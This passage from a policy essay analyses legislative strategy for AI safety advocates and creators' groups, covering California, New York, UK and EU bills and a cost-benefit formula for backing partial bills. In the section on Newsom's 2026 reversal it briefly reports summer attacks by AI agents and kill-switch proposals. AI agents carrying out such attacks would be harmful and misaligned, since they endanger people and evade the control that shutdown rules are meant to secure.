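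Newsom's veto message supports the suspicion that separate bills gave him political cover. In it, he cited more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days (Newsom, 2024). Without them, he would have found it harder to claim that he was already regulating AI.

In the message, Newsom also objected to SB 1047 itself, saying that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones could be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. In *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found the first objection puzzling because the bill had gone through several rounds of amendment and nobody had reported that the governor took part or made his views known. MultiState put more weight on the technology industry's intense lobbying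 campaign. It also noted that most of the laws Newsom signed regulated how people use AI, whereas SB 1047 regulated the models. AB 2013 does put a duty on developers, but only to disclose information.

Passing separate bills also means that a court can block one law without affecting the others. Within weeks of its signing, a federal judge blocked AB 2839, one of California's new laws on election deepfakes, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The state's new laws on digital replicas of performers were unaffected. A court can often strike down one part of a package and leave the rest, but sponsors have to draft the bill so that the remaining parts work on their own.

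### California after the veto

Newsom signed a narrower frontier safety bill, SB 53, one year after vetoing SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state must set up a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. It omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

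SAG-AFTRA's campaign for SB 1047 may have kept attention on the subject, but the public record suggests that SB 53 also succeeded because its sponsors asked for less and had the governor's help. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study how the state should regulate frontier models. SB 53 followed their report, and Senator Scott Wiener thanked Newsom for working with him on the text. Talking to the governor's office early may have helped more than the letter from Hollywood.

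A few days later, in October 2025, Newsom signed SB 683, which lets courts order the removal of an unauthorized replica while a case is under way. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* describes the union's support for it. Both sides therefore gained in 2025 from bills that were not formally linked.

The results in 2026 were more complicated. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* counted 22 signatures and three vetoes among 25 major privacy and AI bills. Performers gained two more laws:

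- SB 1111 extends existing protections for a person's name, image and likeness to digital replicas.
- SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose when an AI-generated performer appears prominently in an advertisement.

Newsom signed SB 1050 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on September 16. According to Random Lengths News' *New California Law Protects Workers, Requires Disclosures on AI Generated Advertising* (2026), the union sponsored the bill and has often worked with the governor. That relationship may explain the union's record in Sacramento better than the choice between packages and separate bills does.

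Safety advocates gained two laws on audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that SB 813 sets up state oversight of independent organizations that check whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The laws do not appear to require frontier developers to hire auditors, since Newsom's agencies were separately asked that month to propose such a requirement.

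The session's most important failure for creators was the copyright bill AB 412. It would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they used for training and to give copyright holders a way to find out whether a model had been trained on their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026). SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors sponsored the bill.

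LegiScan's *CA AB412* shows that a bill can win every vote and still die in committee. The Assembly passed it 45 to 16 in May 2025, with 18 members not voting. Its author canceled a Senate hearing that July, and the bill stalled until the following spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 12 to 0 in June 2026, but the Appropriations Committee held it on August 13, so the full Senate never voted on it.

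The committee's reasons are unclear from its action, but civil-liberties opposition may have been one. In a letter for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alajaji (2026) called the bill "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that copyright owners could already sue in federal court. Developers also had an obvious interest in stopping it. The bill lapsed when the two-year session ended on November 30, because California does not carry bills over between sessions.

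In 2024 performers got their laws, but the safety advocates' bill was vetoed. In 2026 safety advocates got their auditors, but copyright holders got nothing. SAG-AFTRA can probably get a labeling rule for advertisements passed without outside help, but it may need help with training data. A safety group that offers its votes should therefore offer them on training data.

Combining AB 412 with an audit duty would also add few opponents, since many of the same AI companies would oppose both. The main drawback would be the Electronic Frontier Foundation's opposition to the copyright part, which might not have affected the audit part in a separate bill.

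### Why Newsom returned to the vetoed ideas

In September 2026 Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a "kill switch", outside safety evaluators and reports on a wider range of incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) links the change to the summer's attacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone.

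This change came from events that safety advocates had predicted but did not control, rather than from any alliance or package. It shows how much a bill's chances can change within two years, even when its wording stays similar. A safety group that had permanently given up its kill-switch clause in a 2025 deal would have regretted it by the following autumn.

The agencies' 85-page report came out in November. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that on December 1 Newsom said he would issue an executive order the next week to help agencies prepare for new safety laws. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants mandatory safety evaluations.

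Newsom would have liked a special session, which would let the laws take effect sooner. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thought a session unlikely before January. The new legislature meets briefly on December 7 and returns on January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

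Since AB 412 died, creators' groups must introduce a new bill at about the same time as safety advocates introduce theirs. The creators' groups could ask for a joint schedule, with the same leaders moving both bills through committee together. But safety advocates now have a supportive governor and may not want to wait for a copyright bill that has already failed once. In a 2027 package, the safety side might be the one taking the risk, as the performers would have been in 2024.

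### New York's two sets of laws

New York repeated the California pattern within eight days, with a better result for safety advocates. At SAG-AFTRA's New York office on December 11, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two bills that the union had championed, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. One prohibits using a dead performer's digital replica in an audiovisual work without prior consent. The other requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. That law took effect on June 9, 2026, and covers advertisements that reach New York audiences even if the advertiser is in another state, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI generated performers in advertising*.

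The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier safety bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, passed both houses on June 12. New York Governor Hochul did not sign it until December 19. She had a strong position because a bill the governor has not acted on by the end of the year dies without a formal veto, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

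She used it to propose replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes what the legislators recovered in the negotiations and what they lost:

| Subject | Bill that passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours, including threats the developer thinks are imminent | 15 days, only for incidents that have definitely happened | 72 hours, including incidents the developer reasonably believes have happened |
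| Which companies are covered | Based on the cost of computing | Based on revenue | Based on revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on releasing them | No ban | Developers must give a warning in their safety plan |

The sponsors also won a new state office to oversee AI, with broader authority than California's agencies have. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The revenue test could exempt developers with billions in investment but few sales, as well as some foreign companies. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

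SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made weaker text, but it also made it hard for her to refuse to sign any law, because the largest developers would soon have to comply with nearly the same rules in California. Bores claimed afterward that New York had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". Safety advocates who accept a narrow bill in one state should therefore expect governors elsewhere to offer them the same bill as the whole deal.

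Hochul evidently wanted to sign the performers' bills, so sponsors might have kept the RAISE Act's ban on unsafe releases by tying the bills together. But they had no obvious way to do this after both houses had passed the bills separately. National politics may also explain why she signed the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) points out that President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week earlier. Hochul told voters that Washington did not care about protecting them from AI but she did.

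Hochul presented the performers' laws in similar terms. Her announcement, reproduced in BroadwayWorld's *NY Governor Kathy Hochul Signs Bills to Boost AI Transparency* (2025), called them the first legislation of its kind in the country. A governor who wants credit for leading on AI has a reason to sign both kinds of bill, and Hochul could have had that reason without any agreement between the campaigners.

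### A copyright amendment and a missing safety bill in Britain

British creators tried to attach their demand to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which ministers needed for other purposes. The bill dealt mainly with matters such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data. Ministers were also considering a copyright exception that would have let companies train AI on works unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and filmmakers were furious. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, advised them in March 2025 not to "resist change".

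Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led an effort to amend the bill to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords passed versions of the amendment several times in May and June 2025, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it each time. The dispute delayed the whole bill by about a month. The Lords then gave way, as the unelected chamber usually does, and the bill became law on June 19.

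Creators won a requirement that ministers publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months. Victims of fake intimate images got much more from the same Act, which made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, a clause ministers were willing to accept. Attaching a demand to a bill that must pass can force a government to respond, but the response depends on how strongly the government opposes the demand.

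By the time the report came out in March 2026, ministers had dropped their preference for an opt-out system but had not chosen another policy. British writers therefore avoided the copyright exception they feared, but they still have no right to learn whether a company trained a model on their work.

Safety advocates were waiting for a different bill. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers first planned a short bill requiring those companies to submit models for testing. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed it by at least a year in favor of a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright.

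That bill has not appeared. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one, with a single regulator. A wide bill was, in theory, what an alliance of creators and safety advocates would want, but both groups are still waiting, and a narrow testing bill might have passed in the meantime.

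It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from widening the bill, because ministers also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed such rules, and feared that regulation would drive away investment. A government that doesn't want to regulate can welcome a wide bill because it takes longer to write. Before giving up a narrow bill for a promised broader one, British campaigners should ask for a publication date, and for the narrow bill to go ahead if ministers miss it.

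### The European Union's separate chapters

The AI Act put both agendas into one law. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. The European Commission then asked independent experts to write a code of practice that companies could sign to show that they comply.

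The third draft of the code, in March 2025, displeased both groups. Former negotiators of the Act complained that the draft had weakened the requirements to test models for systemic risks. Days later a coalition that included film producers, book publishers, record companies and journalists said that having no code would be better than adopting this draft. They objected, for example, that the only opt-out the draft treated as binding was robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask web crawlers to stay away and that crawlers often ignore. According to Meyer, the Commission answered both complaints by saying that the code was a compromise.

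The two groups criticized different parts of the code in the same week, which gave them an opportunity to demand changes to both parts before either endorsed it. Meyer's report does not suggest that they coordinated their criticism.

The final code, published in July 2025, had separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies could choose which to sign. Meta signed none of them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far.

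Separate chapters probably helped safety advocates here, because xAI might have refused a single code and never committed to the safety measures. But they also made it easy for a company to reject the copyright chapter while still appearing cooperative. Creators lost less than it seems, because although the code is voluntary, xAI must still comply with the Act's copyright rules and prove in some other way that it does.

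The Commission used a different design in its 2026 "omnibus", a law that amended the AI Act. Businesses wanted more time to comply with the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Starting December 2, 2026, it also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

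This package mostly traded protection from one mundane harm for protection from another. Victims of nudify apps gained a ban, while job applicants rejected by biased programs must wait at least 16 months longer for protection. Safety advocates were not the main parties, since the high-risk duties concern how organizations use AI, not how capable a frontier model is. An alliance that treats "campaigners on present harms" as a single partner could miss a deal like this, which delays protection for some of its members in exchange for protecting others.

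Two other things could explain why the ban passed so quickly. Early in 2026, a public scandal broke out over users asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, so businesses and governments that wanted to delay them had a deadline. The Commission had put its proposed changes to privacy law in a separate bill, which was still under negotiation in the autumn, according to the National Law Review. If the Commission had combined the two bills, the ban on fake nudes might still not have passed.

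### How little the cases prove

None of these legislatures voted on a bill that combined audits or incident reports with rights over voices and likenesses, which is the bill an alliance of safety advocates and creators would most naturally write. The AI Act comes closest, since it includes duties on copyright and systemic risk, but it was a much larger law and was not written as a deal between two campaigns. The cases therefore show how parts of the trade-off work but do not test all of it.

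SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, but both were separate bills, so the form cannot explain the difference. SB 53's narrower wording and the governor's involvement are better explanations. A fair comparison of packages and separate bills would need several similar legislatures that considered the same clauses at the same time, some in a package and some separately.

The cases are also not independent. Hochul copied California's text, SAG-AFTRA lobbied in both states, and many of the same companies opposed the safety bills everywhere. Counting California and New York as two separate confirmations that performers' bills pass more easily would overstate the evidence. The list also leaves out packages that failed before anyone wrote about them, which may make packages look less risky than they are.

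The cases are more useful for working out what to ask about the next bill. In Sacramento, for example, a safety group and a creators' group could count the committee members who support each clause, find out which of them would accept the other clause in return, and ask Becerra's staff whether he would sign both. If the creators' bill lacks votes in the Appropriations Committee, where AB 412 died, linking the bills would put the safety bill at risk there too. The safety group would do better to lobby those committee members for the creators' bill first, then decide whether to link the bills formally once it knows their answers.

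## Working out whether a partial bill is better than none

Suppose a sponsor offers a bill that would punish the makers of "nudify" apps and protect performers' voices, but would put no duties on frontier developers. This is a partial bill, meaning one that meets the demands of some members of an alliance but not others. A safety group has to decide whether it wants the bill to pass, and then what to do about it in public, because a group can think a bill harmful and still have good reasons not to fight it.

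### The calculation

Five quantities determine whether passage is better than failure from one group's point of view:

- B is the direct value of the bill.
- C is the value of what the bill takes away, such as state laws it displaces.
- S is the value of the missing law, which for a safety group might be audits and incident reports.
- p(a) is the chance of winning the missing law later if the partial bill passes.
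- p(r) is the chance of winning it later if the partial bill fails.

If the bill passes, the group gets B − C now and a chance p(a) of S later. If the bill fails, the group's fallback (what it can expect without a deal) is a chance p(r) of S. Passage is therefore better when

B − C > (p(r) − p(a)) × S

The left side is the bill's own benefit, and the right side is the loss if passing it makes the missing law less likely. If passing it makes that law more likely, the right side is negative and the bill has an extra benefit.

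The units don't matter, so it is simplest to set S at 100 and judge everything else against it. A safety group that puts B at 10 would give up ten such bills for one good frontier safety law. B should include the benefit to victims and performers as far as the group cares about them, even if the bill does nothing for AI safety.

Take S = 100, B = 10 and C = 0, and suppose the group thinks passing the partial bill would cut its chance of a frontier law from 0.30 to 0.25. The left side is 10 and the right side is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so passing the bill is better than no bill by 5. If the bill also displaces state frontier laws that the group values at 30, the left side falls to −20 while the right side stays at 5, so passing the bill is worse than no bill by 25.

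All of these inputs are guesses. The table changes one at a time, starting from the first example.

| Change | B − C | (p(r) − p(a)) × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | Passage better by 5 |
| B falls from 10 to 6 | 6 | 5 | Passage better by 1 |
| p(a) rises from 0.25 to 0.35 | 10 | −5 | Passage better by 15 |
| p(a) falls from 0.25 to 0.15 | 10 | 15 | Passage worse by 5 |
| S rises from 100 to 250 | 10 | 12.5 | Passage worse by 2.5 |
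| C rises from 0 to 30 | −20 | 5 | Passage worse by 25 |

When the bill takes nothing away (C is 0), the answer depends on how much passage would change the chance of a frontier law. Each percentage point of change is worth one unit, so the group should no longer want the bill if passage lowers that chance by more than ten points. Nobody can forecast Congress to within ten points several years ahead. The forecast matters much less when C is large. With C at 30, the group should want the bill only if passage would raise the chance of a frontier law by more than 20 points, from 0.30 to above 0.50. C is also easier to estimate than the chances are, because a lawyer can read the bill and list the laws it would displace.

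Some safety advocates will object that S is far more than ten times B, since the missing law might help prevent a catastrophe that kills millions of people. If S is 10,000 and B is still 10, a gap of five points means a loss of 500, and the bill's direct value is almost irrelevant. Only the direction of the gap then matters. The group should oppose a good deepfake bill that makes a frontier law one point less likely, and support a mediocre one that makes it one point more likely. Its decision therefore depends almost entirely on the input it knows least about. The group must also raise C if the bill displaces state frontier laws, because those laws provide some of the same protection as the missing federal law and their value rises with S.

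Both chances should be estimated using the same deadline. An advocate who expects dangerous systems by 2029 should count only laws that would be in force by then. This limit usually shrinks both chances and the gap between them, which makes a harmless partial bill more attractive. It also makes a harmful one worse, because states would have less time to regain what they lost.

The rule also assumes that a failed bill will never pass, but it may pass later. If the same partial bill has an even chance of passing in the next Congress, the group loses only about half of B − C when it fails now. In the first example, the two sides of the comparison are then equal, at 5 each. Sponsors have introduced the NO FAKES Act four times, so a group deciding about that bill should make this correction.

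Staff should write down their estimates separately before discussing them. If one colleague puts p(a) at 0.15 and another at 0.35, they disagree about how Congress works, and should discuss that before debating whether to endorse the bill.

### Support, neutrality and opposition

A group that would prefer the bill to fail still has to ask whether its opposition would achieve anything. Let q be the chance that its opposition is what stops the bill, L the group's loss if the bill passes, and K its loss from opposing an ally, including lost goodwill, staff time and damage to later joint work. Opposing the bill is then worth q × L − K more than staying neutral.

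In the example with C at 30, L is 25. Suppose K is 5. If q is 0.1, opposing the bill gains the group 2.5 on average and loses it 5, so the group should stay neutral. If q is 0.4, opposing gains 10 on average and loses 5, so the group should oppose. The break-even value of q is K divided by L, here 0.2.

Advocates often forget that the chance that the bill would have died anyway does not count toward q. A group that campaigns against a bill with only 35 votes in the Senate has probably used up its goodwill for nothing.

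Opposing a bill may not be worthwhile for any one of several small groups acting alone, even if all of them would be better off opposing it together. If five groups each have a q of 0.1 and act independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the bill is about 0.41. Each group then gains about 10 on average, against the 5 it loses by opposing. A joint letter against a preemption clause is an easy way to oppose together, and it lets the groups share the blame.

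The group should check the value of its support in the same way. Let s be how much its endorsement raises the chance of passage, and G the goodwill the endorsement earns. In the first example, where passage is worth 5 to the group, an endorsement with s at 0.1 is worth only 0.5 plus G. Most of the reason to endorse an ally's harmless bill is therefore the goodwill it earns. This is ordinary logrolling, and the group should ask for something in return.

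The arithmetic can justify endorsing a bill that the group believes does net damage. With L at 25 and s at 0.1, endorsement means a loss of 2.5 for the group, which a goodwill gain of 4 would outweigh. A small group can easily talk itself into this because its own influence is always slight, but if five groups do the same, their combined support may be enough to pass the bill. The group would also have to defend its endorsement to its members once the damage became visible, and estimates of K and G seldom include this.

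In practice, a group can also take a position between the three options. In Sacramento, lobbyists file letters marked "oppose unless amended", which list the changes that would end their opposition. The calculation shows which changes to ask for. In the example with C at 30, the bill becomes acceptable once C falls below 5, so a carve-out for the state frontier laws would be enough, and the group need not demand that the sponsor add audits. An amendment request also strains the alliance less than outright opposition, since the ally can agree to it without losing its own clauses.

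The deepfake bills of 2024 were easy to support. That December, Encode (2024) and Americans for Responsible Innovation led more than 30 organizations in urging House leaders to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act, a companion bill that would let victims sue. The signers included child-advocacy groups and groups that fight sexual exploitation (MacKenzie, *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*). Both bills had already passed the Senate, and neither affected frontier models or displaced a frontier law, so C was about zero for the two safety groups. The campaign introduced them to organizations they would otherwise have had little reason to meet. Encode later organized a letter for California's SB 53, but no one can say how much the earlier campaign helped.

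### A creators' group and a safety-only bill

The same test works for copyright campaigners. Suppose Congress is close to passing a bill with audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and an authors' association has to decide whether to support it. For the association, S is a law that requires consent or payment for training data. It might put B at 4, mostly for the whistleblower protection. It might guess that the chance of getting S is 0.15 if the safety bill fails and 0.13 if it passes, since Congress may feel that it has done enough about AI for a while. On these guesses the association is better off if the bill passes, because the benefit of 4 is larger than the expected loss of 2.

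If the safety bill also bars state laws on AI development, it could displace California's law that makes developers post information about their training data. If the association values that law at 12, the left side becomes −8 and passage is worse than the alternative by 10. With K at 5, the association should oppose the bill only if it has more than an even chance of being the group that stops it. Few authors' associations have that much influence, so the sensible course is to stay out of the fight over the bill as a whole and ask the safety side, which wants the association's goodwill, to insist on an exemption for training-data laws.

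Authors can also seek payment by suing, and Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS Intelligence shows that some copyright owners can defeat a fair use defense. For authors, S is therefore only what a statute would add to what the courts are likely to give them anyway. Safety advocates cannot sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, so creators should be less worried about a safety-only bill than safety advocates are about a deepfake-only one.

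Unlike the authors, a performers' union waiting for the NO FAKES Act has a real chance of getting its missing law in the next Congress. If the union puts that chance at 0.50 and thinks a floor fight over audits would cut it to 0.40, it would lose 10 from passage of the safety bill, more than its B of perhaps 4. The group closest to winning its own law has the most to lose from being crowded out. But if the safety bill is about to pass and its sponsors would add the NO FAKES text, it could raise the union's chances.

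Once the union has its law, the missing law is worth little or nothing, so the right side of the inequality disappears and any B above zero is enough. This fits California in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA's leaders asked the governor to sign SB 1047 a week after he had signed their own bills. It does not explain every signatory. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account of the campaign, counts the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the director Adam McKay as people with a real interest in the subject, so B was never small for them.

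### Does a partial law help or hurt the next one?

The arithmetic doesn't settle the most disputed question, which is whether p(a) is higher or lower than p(r). Some advocates think it is higher, because a first law makes a second easier to pass. Others think it is lower, because a first law reduces the pressure for a second.

The optimists have three arguments. A first law sets a precedent, so opponents can no longer say that Congress doesn't regulate AI. It also puts officials in charge of the subject, and an agency that already collects reports can take on audits more easily than a new one could. Finally, some people will profit from the regulation and lobby for more of it.

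Climate policy researchers have studied this question for longer than anyone in AI policy. Many economists regard a carbon price (a tax or tradable permit that makes emitters pay) as the most efficient measure, but few governments could pass one at first. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how weaker measures might make stricter ones possible. It lists four barriers to strict policy: cost, opposition from established industries, weak institutions, and the fear that other jurisdictions will free-ride. An early law helps if it lowers the barrier that most limits policy at the time. The next law can then be as strict as the second most limiting barrier allows.

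Their examples come from California and Germany. Decades of energy policy in California had given utilities and renewable-energy companies a stake in the system, and in 2010 those companies opposed a ballot initiative that would have gutted the state's greenhouse gas rules. When a German government that wanted more renewable power took office in 1998, the economics ministry, which traditionally favored established energy companies, was in charge of energy bills. In 2002 the environment minister got responsibility for renewable energy moved to his own ministry, which removed an obstacle and let his staff build expertise.

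Jonas Meckling, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2015 that governments should begin with benefits for clean industries. A carbon price hurts a few well-organized firms and helps a scattered public, so it tends to lose. Subsidies create equally organized firms on the other side. Their main evidence, reported in Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, was that of 54 jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing before 2013, nearly two-thirds had first adopted a quota for renewable power or a guaranteed price for it. Meckling said in CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015) that the more green industries grow, the stronger the coalitions for cutting emissions become. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) concludes that legislators' first steps should build the interest groups that will support the later ones.

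The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out places that passed subsidies but did not go on to adopt a carbon price. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) partly addresses this. It sorts the climate policies of the G20 countries and 18 other large emitters into eight types. Countries that adopted a carbon price had first adopted all or almost all of the other types, and they took 5 to 18 years on average to introduce the price. In a given year, countries that adopted a carbon price already had more climate policies than comparable countries that did not. Adopters with more policies also tended to set a higher price.

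But causation could run in either direction, as the study acknowledges. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to soften its effects, in which case the early laws didn't make the later one possible. The study also had to drop some of the pioneers of carbon pricing, including Sweden, Norway and Finland, because it lacked complete data on them. Pahle and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with causation. They write that to show a real sequence, a researcher must establish that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They say this is very hard to do rigorously.

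US climate policy since 2022 is the best reason for doubt. The Inflation Reduction Act offered nearly $400 billion in grants, tax incentives and loan guarantees for climate and energy, and its designers hoped the investment would win supporters in both parties. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were slated for Republican-controlled districts. In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) named 32 Republican representatives who might oppose a full repeal in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*. That July, Congress repealed much of the law anyway. According to The New Republic, the cuts hit the parts that would have reduced emissions most.

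Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, calls the repeal "the nail in the coffin" for the theory that early benefits build lasting support. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* gives the theory a qualified defense, arguing that large partisan laws nearly always provoke a backlash. This reading seems fairer to the theory than Nordhaus's, since three years is a short time to build an industry. The repeal is still bad news for anyone who expects a first law to build the support it needs to survive. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* gives some reasons why this law didn't. Residents often didn't connect local projects with the federal law, and few workers organized to protect it.

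An early law can also create supporters who oppose the next step. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable-energy companies, which depend on subsidies, resisted a stricter carbon price that would have replaced those subsidies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, list lock-in and firms' excess profits among the main dangers of starting with benefits, although they think the approach works politically. Starting with benefits also doesn't make later measures milder. In the computer model of the American energy system in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a strategy that began with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later. A safety advocate should expect the same of a deepfake law, since it does not reduce the need for audits.

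Air-pollution law shows that a partial law can lead to stricter rules or make them harder to pass. Under the Clean Air Act, California can seek federal permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones, and other states may then copy California's. This has happened repeatedly, and federal standards have become stricter in turn. But regulators have also commonly exempted older plants from the strict limits on new ones. Pahle and colleagues cite research showing that these exemptions are hard to reverse because the owners of old plants have a strong incentive to keep them. This suggests that a partial bill is more likely to lead to a stricter one if it lets some jurisdictions go further and does not exempt existing companies.

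Health insurance is a more ambiguous case. Supporters of a "public option", a government plan that would compete with private insurers, accepted the Affordable Care Act of 2010 without it. The law has survived attempts at repeal, but Congress has never added the public option. The act may have reduced the pressure for further reform, or the public option may never have had enough votes to pass.

The pessimists about AI also have more direct evidence in Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which he defended by citing the narrower AI bills he had just signed. Voters seem harder to satisfy, judging by the Annenberg survey, so a partial bill probably uses up political will mainly among officials, who can point to it when asked what they have done.

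For a negotiator weighing a particular bill, the most useful idea in the climate research is that an early law helps when it lowers the barrier blocking the next one. For federal frontier safety bills, the main barriers are opposition from AI companies, a Senate that needs 60 votes, and a president who scorns the subject. A deepfake-only law would lower none of these. It would give the FTC more work on image removal, create business for firms that sell takedown software, and please performers who have no stake in audits. It probably wouldn't do much harm either. A gap of a few points in either direction seems a fair guess, so the choice would depend on B and C.

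Even a weak law that registers auditors or requires incident reports is different. Auditing firms would be AI policy's closest equivalent to solar companies, because they would earn more if Congress made audits compulsory. They might lobby to keep the audits easy, as Germany's renewable companies defended their subsidies, but they would want audits to exist. An office that reads incident reports would know which companies had failures and could tell legislators. For such a bill, p(a) could well exceed p(r).

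The worst case is a partial bill that gives AI companies the preemption they want. A single national rule is the main thing Congress can offer them in return for audits. If they get it in a deepfake bill, they have little reason to negotiate again. The same clause therefore raises C and lowers p(a). In the example with C at 30, leaving p(a) at 0.25 would be optimistic. If p(a) is 0.10, the right side rises to 20 and the bill falls short by 40.

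Even the optimists' evidence involves waits of 5 to 18 years. That might be acceptable for a carbon price, though climate scientists would dispute it, but it is too slow for an advocate who expects very dangerous AI within five years. AI laws have sometimes moved faster. California replaced a vetoed frontier bill with a narrower law within a year, but that speed depended on a governor who wanted the change.

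### Whether some deals are wrong at any price

So far the argument has been about whether a compromise's gains outweigh its losses. Some members of any alliance will feel that this misses the point, because there are things one should not trade.

*Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2013) distinguishes agreement on common ground, where everyone already shares the relevant value, from a classic compromise, in which each side gives up something it thinks it deserves. Support for whistleblower protection is common ground for safety advocates and creators. A safety group that helps to pass NO FAKES in return for votes on audits is making a classic compromise. Gutmann and Thompson think that searching for common ground usually yields too little, and that the key question about any deal is whether it improves on the status quo.

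The status quo here means whatever will happen if legislators do nothing, which can be worse than the present. If Congress passes no AI bill for two years, companies will release more capable models and better voice cloners. A partial bill should be compared with that future, and p(r) is a forecast about it.

Gutmann and Thompson also discuss the worry that a deal now will block a better reform later. They accept that this can be a good reason to reject a particular deal, but say that anyone who argues from long-term forecasts must let the other side do the same, for example by predicting how a refusal would affect future cooperation. In the terms used above, anyone who counts p(r) must also count p(a) and K. Gutmann and Thompson are suspicious of the "perpetual hope" that waiting will always bring something better.

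They reject any fixed limit on compromise, including the popular rule that one may trade interests but never principles. Most principles allow partial success, and a line drawn in advance rules out good deals that no one has thought of yet. They see a place for refusal in election campaigns and social movements, which need people who will not settle. In an alliance, a group like ControlAI can keep demanding a ban on superintelligence while Americans for Responsible Innovation bargains over audits, as long as neither attacks the other for its approach.

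One survey found that people are less open to compromise on an issue the more important they think it is. This explains why a safety group can easily give way on takedown deadlines but finds it intolerable to do so on audits, while a performers' union feels the reverse. This difference makes a trade between them possible, but it also means that each side will underrate what the other has given up.

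The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks there is a limit to compromise. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), he defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. He adds that the people who suffer are usually not party to the agreement. Britain and France gave away part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938 without its consent, though Margalit thinks that deal was rotten mainly because it was made with Hitler.

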